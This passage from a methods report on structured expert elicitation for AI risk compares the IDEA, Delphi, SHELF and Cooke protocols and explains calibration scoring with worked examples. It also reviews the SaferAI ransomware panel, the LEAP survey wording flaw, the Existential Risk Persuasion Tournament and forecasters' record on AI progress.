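A panel need not be large. In the reef study, groups of five to nine people did as well on average as all 58 finishers combined. Hanea and colleagues report from other research that one odd answer can move the result a lot when there are fewer than five experts, and that each extra person beyond twelve adds little. Recruiting a few spares is wise, since 18 of the 76 reef participants withdrew before the second round.

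### Briefing the experts and getting first estimates

Preparation takes between two weeks and four months, depending mostly on how clear the questions are at the start. At least two specialists from outside the panel should review the drafts. The organisers then hold an opening call to explain the purpose and go through the questions. From then until the discussion, panel members may consult anyone except each other.

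Many specialists have never had to express their knowledge as a probability, so they need some training. Hemming and colleagues suggest practice questions whose answers will soon be known, such as tomorrow's weather or next week's share prices. Murray and colleagues gave their security experts simple calibration exercises and advice on good forecasting practice.

Including past data in the briefing papers can make a question clearer, but experts may then stay too close to the figures they have just read. The IDEA guide recommends holding most background material back until after the first round. Murray and colleagues instead supplied base rates, incident reports and similar historical cases along with the questions. This makes sense for estimating uplift, because experts who start from different ideas of the risk without AI would give answers that are hard to compare. But the panel's answers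 can't then serve as an independent check on the risk without AI.

The experts give their first estimates privately, with written reasons. The reasons help the facilitator see whether two experts disagree about the facts or have read the question differently. Later readers can also use them to tell which estimates to revisit if, say, a new defence makes an assumption obsolete. Long questionnaires wear people out, so Hemming and colleagues advise no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work.

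### IDEA's four-part question

For a quantity such as the number of criminal groups that will attempt a certain attack next year, IDEA asks four things in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

Asking for "plausible" limits discourages experts from giving ranges too wide to be useful. Asking for the extremes first should make them think about how the value could be unusually low or high before they settle on a best guess. The confidence scale starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean that the expert thinks the truth probably lies outside the range, which people rarely believe.

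Since experts choose their own confidence levels, the analyst has to rescale their ranges before comparing them. Write L, B and U for the lowest value, best guess and highest value, C for the stated confidence and S for the level the analyst wants. The rescaled limits are

lower = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert's best guess is 30 attacker groups, and they are 60% confident that the true number is between 20 and 50. To rescale this range to 80% confidence, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60, or 1.33. The lower limit becomes 30 − 13.3 = 16.7 and the upper limit becomes 30 + 26.7 = 56.7.

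This rule is easy to explain but only approximate. If the expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve on each side of the best guess, the right multiplier would be 1.52, and the interval would run from 14.8 to 60.5. Linear rescaling can also produce impossible values. For example, an expert might give an attack a 10% success rate, with a range of 2% to 30% and 50% confidence. Rescaling to 90% confidence gives a lower limit of −4.4%, which the analyst has to cut off at zero, although the expert never suggested that the attack might always fail.

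Hemming and colleagues accept these flaws because the rescaled intervals are mainly for display during the discussion, and experts can correct them in the second round. For the final calculation, a fitted probability distribution is better, which is what Murray and colleagues use. The analyst should then tell the experts in advance how the calculation will treat their best guesses, because the four-part question doesn't specify whether a best guess is the most likely value, the median or the mean. If an expert gives 100 attackers as the mean and the analyst treats it as the most likely value, the skewed range in the earlier PERT example would make the estimate 50% too high.

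IDEA drops the fourth part when the question is about the probability of a single event, such as an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030. The event will either happen or not, so nobody could check whether its "true probability" fell within the expert's range. Hanea and colleagues still advise asking for a lowest and highest probability to help experts think, but using only the best guess in later calculations. The SaferAI panel could use all four parts even for probabilities of success, because each is the share of many attacks that succeed.

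### Discussion, revision and the record

Before the discussion, the analyst looks for slips, such as 0.2 in a box meant for percentages, and asks the expert about them instead of guessing. Each expert then receives a graph of everyone's answers under codenames. The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could happen to make the value so high or so low. The aim is to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, and the experts don't have to agree. Afterwards, they privately give their second, final estimates.

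The starfish question shows how much one misunderstanding can matter. In one group, all but one of the experts expected at most 0.5 starfish per two-minute survey, but the remaining estimate was so high that the group's average was 10.16. After the discussion the average fell to 0.32, and the true figure was 0.14. During the reef study's email discussion, one participant realised that their answer of 60 was a mistake and changed it to 0.6. If the analyst had deleted the outlier without asking about it, the average would have looked just as sensible, but nobody would have known whether the expert had made a slip or had a good reason.

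The experts review the final results before the organisers publish them. The published record should include each expert's second-round answers as well as the group's, because a group figure of 10% could mean that everyone said about 10%, or that half the panel said 1% and the other half 19%. It should also include the experts' reasons, any changes to the questions and the number of people who dropped out. The IDEA guide leaves dropouts out of the final average. In the reef study, including dropouts' first-round answers would have made the groups slightly less accurate.

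### How Delphi, IDEA, SHELF and Cooke's method differ

IDEA is a modified form of Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In a classic Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again, without talking to each other directly. This repeats until the answers change little between rounds.

The Sheffield method, SHELF, relies most on discussion. Experts first write down their own judgements and then discuss them at length with a facilitator. They try to agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to the discussion. In later versions, if they cannot agree, the analyst uses an average of the remaining views.

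Roger Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, traditionally relies on individual interviews. An interviewer asks each expert for several points on a distribution, typically the values they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The experts agree beforehand to accept a formula that combines their answers, giving more weight to experts who do well on seed questions.

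| Protocol | Anonymity | Interaction | Who produces the final distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Answers are anonymous throughout | Written feedback between rounds | The analyst, usually from the last round's median and spread |
| IDEA | Answers appear under codenames, though the experts may meet | One discussion between two private rounds | The analyst, by a formula |
| SHELF | Experts know each other and share their first judgements | Long discussion with a facilitator | The group, by agreement if possible |
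| Cooke | Reports name the experts but do not link them to their answers | Individual interviews, sometimes after a joint meeting about the questions | The analyst, by a performance-weighted formula |

Delphi suits a large, scattered panel, especially one in which junior members might defer to senior ones. But its written summaries may never reveal that two people read a question differently. IDEA is better at exposing such misunderstandings and still requires few resources, so it is a sensible default for a small panel with many quantities to estimate.

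SHELF is worth the effort when a decision depends on one or two quantities and the decision-maker needs a single distribution with a full explanation. It would be very slow for the 50 estimates that SaferAI needed from each expert. It also depends on a facilitator who can stop one person from dominating, and Hanea and colleagues know of no study that measures how much the facilitator's skill matters. Cooke's method is attractive when experts disagree sharply and the analyst has good seed questions to test them on, but such questions are hard to find for AI risk.

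Hanea and colleagues also found no large, well-designed experiment that compares these protocols with one another. The choice of protocol therefore has to be based on practical needs and on evidence about the protocols' separate parts.

### Anchoring, overconfidence and group pressure

Anchoring means staying too close to a number you have already seen or thought of. IDEA is designed to limit it by holding back background figures, keeping the first estimates private and asking for the extremes before the best guess. The evidence for asking for the extremes first is surprisingly weak. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) tested 550 members of the public on questions such as what percentage of an adult's bones are in the head. Some gave their best guess first and others last. The order made a statistically significant difference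 to accuracy in only one of nine tests, and it did not affect the calibration of the intervals.

Even so, the average error was slightly smaller in all nine comparisons when the best guess came last. The overall reduction in each experiment was between 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Asking for the best guess last may therefore help a little, and it takes no extra work. But if an analyst has already shown the panel an influential figure, the order of the questions probably won't remove the resulting bias.

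Overconfidence is a bigger problem. In a doctoral dissertation, Haran reports that people's 90% intervals typically contain the right answer only about half the time. An analyst who treated these as true 90% intervals would badly understate the chance of extreme losses.

The four-part question seems to reduce overconfidence. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested it in three small studies with specialists in health and ecology. After rescaling, the experts' 80% intervals contained the truth 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but much better than in most earlier research. In two of the studies, the four-part question reduced overconfidence by an estimated 0.61 standard deviations compared with a format that fixes the confidence level in advance. The 95% interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit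 could be large or close to zero.

Other formats may do better. Haran's method divides the whole range of possible values into intervals and asks for the probability of each one, which makes it harder to forget the extremes. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a computer tool that works out a person's range from a series of choices. In four experiments, the tool produced much less overconfidence than eight methods that asked for values directly. Either format might be too laborious for dozens of quantities, but could be worthwhile for the two or three that affect the result most.

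Group pressure is the main argument against letting experts talk to each other. People may defer to a senior colleague or drop a good objection because nobody else has raised it. Delphi avoids the problem by preventing direct discussion, and Cooke's method avoids it by questioning people separately. IDEA allows discussion but keeps the second estimates private and doesn't ask for consensus. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to score emerging issues, kept scores anonymous in both rounds for this reason. SHELF offers the least protection against group pressure, since the experts must try to agree in front of each other.

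The reef study found little sign that participants gave in to the group. They changed a median of only three of their 13 best guesses, so they seem to have preferred their own first answers to other people's. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups' 80% intervals contained the truth 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second. The groups' best guesses improved less, as only about half of the changes brought them closer to the truth.

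The discussion may not have caused these improvements. Hemming and colleagues had no control group that answered twice without discussion, and some participants might have corrected themselves anyway. The evidence for discussion is strongest where it exposes a misread question, as it did with the starfish, and weaker where everyone has understood the question.

### When a question measures something else

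Reviewing the questions beforehand doesn't always catch bad wording. The agencies that collected the reef data had checked the questions, but two of the 14 turned out to be ambiguous. A more consequential case occurred in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The institute had asked the experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description at the end of 2030, as quoted in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). The experts had forecast how the panelists would vote, but the report presented this as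 the probability of an event.

The two numbers can differ a lot, as titotal shows in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. To adapt one of titotal's examples, suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is then 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. LEAP scores these answers by squared error, so 35% is also the expert's best answer. An expert who thought the panel would choose among the three scenarios at random would answer 33%, whatever they believed about AI.

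A footnote in the original report described a third question, the probability that the panel would choose "rapid". If the institute's own staff could confuse these questions, some respondents probably did too. The full question took up three and a half pages, most of them describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster who took part later admitted misreading it. The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". But nobody can tell how many people answered the question as written, so it is hard to know what the 23% measures.

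The institute had a good reason for the unusual wording. In 2030 people may still disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes and score the forecasts against them. The institute also pointed out that its main findings rest on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agrees that a flaw in one question out of 18 doesn't discredit the report. titotal suggests asking experts first for their own probability of each scenario and then, separately, for a forecast of the panel's votes. This makes the survey a little longer but gives the institute both the experts' opinions and forecasts it can score.

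An analyst could catch this kind of mistake by testing the question on two or three outsiders before sending it out, asking them to explain it in their own words and work through an invented case. The confusion would have become clear if a tester believed the chance of rapid progress was 23%, expected the votes described above and still wrote 23%.

### SaferAI's ransomware panel

SaferAI ran one of the few full structured elicitations for an AI risk model. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The panel estimated how AI would change the risk of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, each tied to a benchmark task, which made 50 estimates per round. Each estimate consisted of four numbers and a written reason.

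The experts answered in their own time and met online between the two rounds for a discussion led by superforecasters. To reduce the work, the researchers left out any step that attackers already completed at least 85% of the time without AI, because AI could not raise that rate much. A single risk model could still take each expert up to a month of part-time work, so the researchers used language models as panellists for the other eight.

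The experts disagreed much more about open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about these quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

Part of the reason may be arithmetic. If attackers already complete a step 60% of the time, even a perfect AI system can't raise that rate by more than two-thirds, so experts' estimates can't differ very much. The number of attackers has no such ceiling, and one expert might expect it to rise from 100 to 120 while another expects 1,000. Murray and colleagues think the growing spread also reflects real uncertainty about what solving the hardest tasks would mean for crime, but they can't separate the two explanations with their data.

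Either way, the disagreement affects the final estimate, because the risk equation multiplies its quantities together. If two experts differ by a factor of eight on the number of attackers and agree on everything else, their estimates of total damage also differ by a factor of eight. More work on a step's success rate would not close that gap, so the time would be better spent finding out what limits the number of attackers, such as the difficulty of recruiting skilled people or laundering ransom payments.

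Some answers suggest that experts lost track of the task. One expert's value for a world with AI was only a third of the value without it, apparently after the expert overlooked the figure in the briefing. Another gave identical answers for all five capability levels of one quantity. Overall, the panel's estimates of risk rose steadily with task difficulty, but this isn't strong evidence that the benchmark tracks risk. The experts saw all the task descriptions together, so they may have felt that harder tasks should get higher numbers.

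Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as one might expect from people who take their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38, but it varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.80 for another. At 0.08, an expert's stated uncertainty is barely related to how unusual the answer is. The expert could be overconfident or could know something that the other eight do not. The panel's answers alone are not enough to tell which, because the true values are unknown and the whole group may be wrong.

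## Testing whether the experts are calibrated

An analyst can test the panel on seed questions to learn whether an expert with unusual answers and narrow ranges is overconfident or well informed. Roger Cooke's classical model uses the answers to score each expert, then converts the scores into weights.

A good seed question comes from the experts' own field but has an answer they don't already know. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of foodborne illness for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. Experts answer each question with the method's usual 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

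### The calibration score

The three values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest range, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures how far the results depart from this pattern. Write N for the number of seed questions, pᵢ for the expected share in range i, and sᵢ for the share of true answers that fell there. The statistic is

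2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The statistic is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. If an expert is well calibrated and the questions are independent, it roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for how much mismatch to expect by chance. The calibration score is the p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so a high score is good.

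Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions, and 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the true values fall in the four ranges. Four of the ten true values are then outside the expert's 90% intervals, when about one would be expected. The two outer ranges contribute 2 × 0.2 × ln 4 = 0.555 to the sum and the two middle ones contribute 2 × 0.3 × ln(2/3) = −0.243, for a total of 0.311. Multiplying this by 20, twice the number of questions, gives a statistic of 6.2 and a calibration score of about 0.10. If the same proportions held over 20 questions, the statistic would be 12.5 and the score about 0.006, because 20 questions give much stronger evidence that the intervals are too narrow. Scores are therefore comparable only after adjusting for the number of questions.

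Excessive caution also lowers the score, but it is hard to detect with ten questions. If all the true values fall inside the 90% intervals, half on each side of the median, the score is 0.55 with ten questions and 0.24 with 20. Cooke and colleagues point out that a perfectly calibrated expert's scores would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. The difference between 0.4 and 0.7 therefore means very little, unlike the difference between 0.4 and 0.0004.

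*Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) examined 33 studies that used the classical model between 2006 and 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

### Information, weights and the cut-off

An expert can be well calibrated by giving very wide intervals, so the classical model also scores information, meaning how concentrated an expert's distribution is. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extends it a little at both ends, usually by 10%. A distribution spread evenly over this background range scores zero. For any other, the score is

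Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the share of the background range that the expert's range i takes up. Suppose the background runs from 0 to 100 attacker groups. An expert whose three values are 20, 30 and 40 scores 1.16, while one who answers 10, 30 and 50 scores 0.58. Halving the width of the interval has doubled the score. The analyst averages these scores over the seed questions, and uses a logarithmic scale for quantities that span several orders of magnitude.

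An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The group's distribution is then the weighted average of the experts' distributions. Here is how three invented experts would fare with a very low cut-off:

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.290 | 71% |
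| B | 0.10 | 1.16 | 0.116 | 29% |
| C | 0.0001 | 2.00 | 0.0002 | 0.05% |

Expert C gave the narrowest intervals but has almost no influence. Calibration has the most effect on the product of the two scores because it varies much more than information. In the 33 studies, the best-calibrated expert on a panel typically had a calibration score 890,000 times as high as the worst (Colson and Cooke, 2017, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*).

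The cut-off gives experts a reason to be honest, because with it they can expect the best score in the long run only if they state what they believe. The theory requires a cut-off but doesn't determine its value, so the analyst tries different values and keeps the one that gives the group's distribution the highest product of calibration and information on the seed questions. In the example, any cut-off between 0.10 and 0.50 would leave only expert A. In at least 12 of the 33 studies, one version of the method also gave all the weight to a single expert. Cooke defends this by arguing that a smaller group already captures what the excluded experts had to say. Some practitioners, such as the volcano specialist Willy Aspinall, prefer a cut-off low enough to keep everyone. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, considers this inconsistent with the theory but concedes that it has worked well.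 An AI company or regulator that has recruited nine experts for the variety of their views may also find it easier to defend keeping them all.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in the 33 studies, and performance weights did better in 32. This comparison favours performance weights because it uses the same seed questions they were calculated from. Testing on the questions each study was meant to answer would be better, but their answers rarely become known. Researchers therefore calculate the weights from some of the seed questions and test them on the rest.

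In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) removed one seed question at a time, calculated the weights from the others, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do better in at least nine studies about one time in five. Other researchers extended this approach to more studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights in one analysis but not in another.

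Cooke replies that removing one question at a time biases the test against performance weights. Suppose two experts give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. Their forecasts fit the data equally well, so the experts get equal weights, and their average forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes a tail, the forecast of the expert who favours heads fits the remaining tosses four times as well, so that expert gets four times the weight. The weighted forecast then gives the removed tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the weights always favour the expert who thought the removed toss less likely. The objection is sound, and the bias matters most when there are few seed questions, as in most of these studies.

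Cooke instead split the seed questions in half, calculated weights from one half and tested them on the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of 26 comparisons. But these came from only 13 studies, two from each study with the same experts, so they are weaker evidence than 26 separate trials. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split in 62 studies, and performance weights did better in 45 of them.

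Colson and Cooke chose to use 80% of the questions to set the weights. With ten seed questions, there are 45 ways to pick eight and test the weights on the other two. Averaged over all such splits, performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Their combined score was typically 1.4 times as high, compared with 3.4 times when the same questions were used to set and test the weights. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

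These wins depend on what the score measures. On new questions, performance weights were less well calibrated than equal weights, with an average calibration score of 0.43 against 0.54, and won because they gave narrower distributions. Cooke and colleagues think this trade is worthwhile because the loss of calibration is small on a scale where experts' scores differ by factors of thousands. They are probably right for the success rate of a phishing attack, but an analyst who mainly worries about extreme losses has more reason to keep the wider distribution from equal weights.

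Clemen also asked whether Cooke's method rewards honesty on each separate question. It does not, because it scores only the overall pattern of answers. Cooke explains this choice with an example of two forecasters who each predict rain on 1,000 days, using probabilities from 5% to 95% equally often. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it never rains on the days given less than 50% and always rains on the others. The second forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong as frequencies, but they get a better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17, where lower is better. They are also more useful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Cooke's method is for people who need the stated uncertainty to be right, as they do when an estimate feeds into a longer calculation.

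There is good evidence that some experts are better at this than others. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. If differences between experts were due to luck, the best member of a shuffled panel should score about as well as the best member of the real one. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones far more than we would expect by chance, with p-values between one in a million and one in a trillion.

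Results for single studies still vary widely. In a study of how people respond to bioterror agents, a topic fairly close to AI misuse, performance weights scored about twice as well as equal weights. In a study on surgery, they scored less than half as well. Performance weights help most when the panel includes someone who is very well calibrated. Removing one seed question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three, so a study needs at least about ten, and preferably more.

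### Finding seed questions for AI catastrophe

Analysts can write seed questions for several parts of a cyber risk model. Experts could estimate last quarter's median ransom payment before a security firm publishes it, or the results of an ongoing uplift experiment. They could also predict a new AI model's benchmark scores just before its release. These seed questions resemble the quantities the analyst needs, so it is reasonable to expect an expert's calibration to carry over.

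This is much harder to argue for the probability of a catastrophe. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes a long dispute about this step. Bolger and Rowe argue that seed questions mostly test how well people express uncertainty, so someone who knows little but admits it can outscore a knowledgeable but overconfident specialist. They see no reason why that skill should help with the real question. Cooke answers that the weights are meant to reward calibration and that there is no reason to doubt it would carry over.

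Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement deserves special trust only where the local causes of an event are well understood. They consider it weakest where there is little relevant history and the causes are obscure. Both conditions apply to AI catastrophe. This is another argument for dividing a catastrophe into steps, some of which have well-understood causes.

Seed questions are also a weak test of how well experts estimate very small probabilities. Suppose one expert gives each of ten independent events a 2% chance, another gives each 0.3%, and none of them happens. That outcome had an 82% chance if the first expert was right and a 97% chance if the second was, so it barely helps to distinguish between them. An analyst would need about 150 such events, none of which happened, to reject the 2% figure at the conventional 5% level. The classical model's usual questions don't help,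 because they cover nothing more extreme than the outer 5% of a distribution.

A set of seed questions made up of AI benchmarks can penalise an expert repeatedly for one mistake. The calibration score treats the questions as independent, but an expert who expects AI progress to slow soon will underestimate every benchmark. If ten results all exceed the expert's 95% values, the calibration score is less than one in a trillion, but it is 0.11 if the analyst counts them as one mistake. A fair set of seed questions would therefore include few benchmarks and more questions about attackers, defenders, spending and adoption.

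In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe the general problem as "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Later that year, Karger and Tetlock helped run a tournament designed partly to test whether short-run accuracy could serve as such a proxy.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were roughly half superforecasters and half experts in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats. They answered questions about events within a couple of years and events up to 2100. In four stages, they made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their answers. The institute rewarded accuracy and also paid prizes for persuasive explanations.

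No one can pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives the median forecasts for AI. In these forecasts, a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction again means a population below 5,000.

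| AI risk | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' figures are six to eight times as high as the superforecasters' for 2100, and 200 times as high for extinction by 2030. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The median was 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. So the groups disagreed about how dangerous such AI would be, not only about when it would arrive.

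Four months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about a future so distant that they would never be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

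The experts were not a random sample of AI researchers. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quoted figures from the full report. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts' median might have been different if the institute had recruited elsewhere.

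Reciprocal scoring did not settle who was right either. In both groups, people who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of the risk. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community and have often discussed forecasts with each other, so the advantage is at least as much a sign of familiarity as of insight.

The wording of the question can matter more than any of these differences. In a separate survey of the public, the institute found that estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in a million", instead of percentages. The effect is probably smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, but the institute did not test this. An analyst eliciting very small probabilities could ask half the panel for odds and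 half for percentages, then compare the answers.

### How the XPT forecasters did on short-run questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that the two groups had given to four results in AI:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
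| Score reached on MMLU (academic multiple-choice questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening. But faster progress in language models would make all four more likely, so together they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

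Forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide to be captured directly from the air as actually was. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the average participant did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

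The correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk was close to zero for every risk. So an analyst can't use the accuracy scores to decide between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%.

### More recent forecasts of AI progress

Later forecasters have mostly made the same mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened and concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

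Some of the errors are very large. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In August 2025 Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but the score had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies' combined revenue passed $100 billion in July.

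Todd attributes part of the error to two habits. The first was to assume in early 2025 that the recent acceleration might fade, and to forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The second was to extend benchmark scores in a straight line. On the trend Todd describes, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to one from 10% to 20%, whereas a straight line would go from 10% to only 12%. Analysts can correct the second habit by forecasting on the log-odds scale, where those two rises are closer in size.

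*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, provides a similar partial check. It covers a LEAP survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. One question was about the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, as measured by the evaluator METR. Length here means the time a human expert needs for the task. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, while the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress that forecasters expected over about eight months had therefore come within three weeks. However, this is only one of the dozens of questions LEAP has asked.

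Some groups came closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a survey about that year's benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Cybench is one of the two benchmarks in SaferAI's cyber risk models, so an analyst who had used these forecasts to predict when cyber risk would rise would have predicted too late a date. The forecasting site Metaculus reviewed its own yes-or-no questions about AI and found a Brier score of 0.207, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

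### Progress, harm and the distant future

This record does not show that forecasters also underestimate the danger from AI, or that those with the best recent scores should be trusted about 2100.

The evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress is strong. It comes from several groups over several years, and nearly all the large errors are underestimates. It is strongest for mathematics, coding and other tasks with checkable answers, and weaker for AI's wider effects. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little change in GDP or employment by now.

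There is almost no evidence on whether forecasters are miscalibrated about harm. The XPT groups put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% and 0.35%, so both would have predicted none so far. An error about capability also does not translate directly into an error about harm, because harm depends on attackers adopting the new tools and defenders failing to respond, and forecasters may have misjudged these in either direction. The economic forecasts show that people can be badly wrong about what AI can do but roughly right about its short-run effects.

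The XPT's conditional forecasts give a rough idea of how much the correction might matter. Among superforecasters who answered the later survey, the median chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. These answers imply that becoming certain of AGI by 2070 would raise their forecast about fourfold, which is still below the 2% that the experts gave without assuming AGI by then. The increase could be larger if AGI arrives in the 2020s than in the 2060s, because there would be less time to prepare. But faster progress alone would not bring the two groups together, because they disagree about what AGI would do.

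We don't yet know whether short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy, because no long-run question has been settled. The XPT found that accurate and inaccurate forecasters held similar views about long-run risk, but the accurate ones could still turn out to be better judges of it. The institute plans to compare participants' accuracy on questions due in 2024, 2030 and 2050. The 2030 results will mostly concern things like research spending, energy costs and AI milestones, so they could show that forecasting skill lasts for eight years, but not that it extends from ordinary events to catastrophes.

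## Combining the experts' numbers by a simple rule

After a panel gives its final answers, the analyst usually needs one number to put into a risk model or report. Pooling means calculating that number with a fixed rule, such as a mean or a median. The choice of rule makes little difference when the experts roughly agree, but when they disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe, two reasonable rules can give answers that differ by a factor of six.

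### A panel split between 20% and 0.12%

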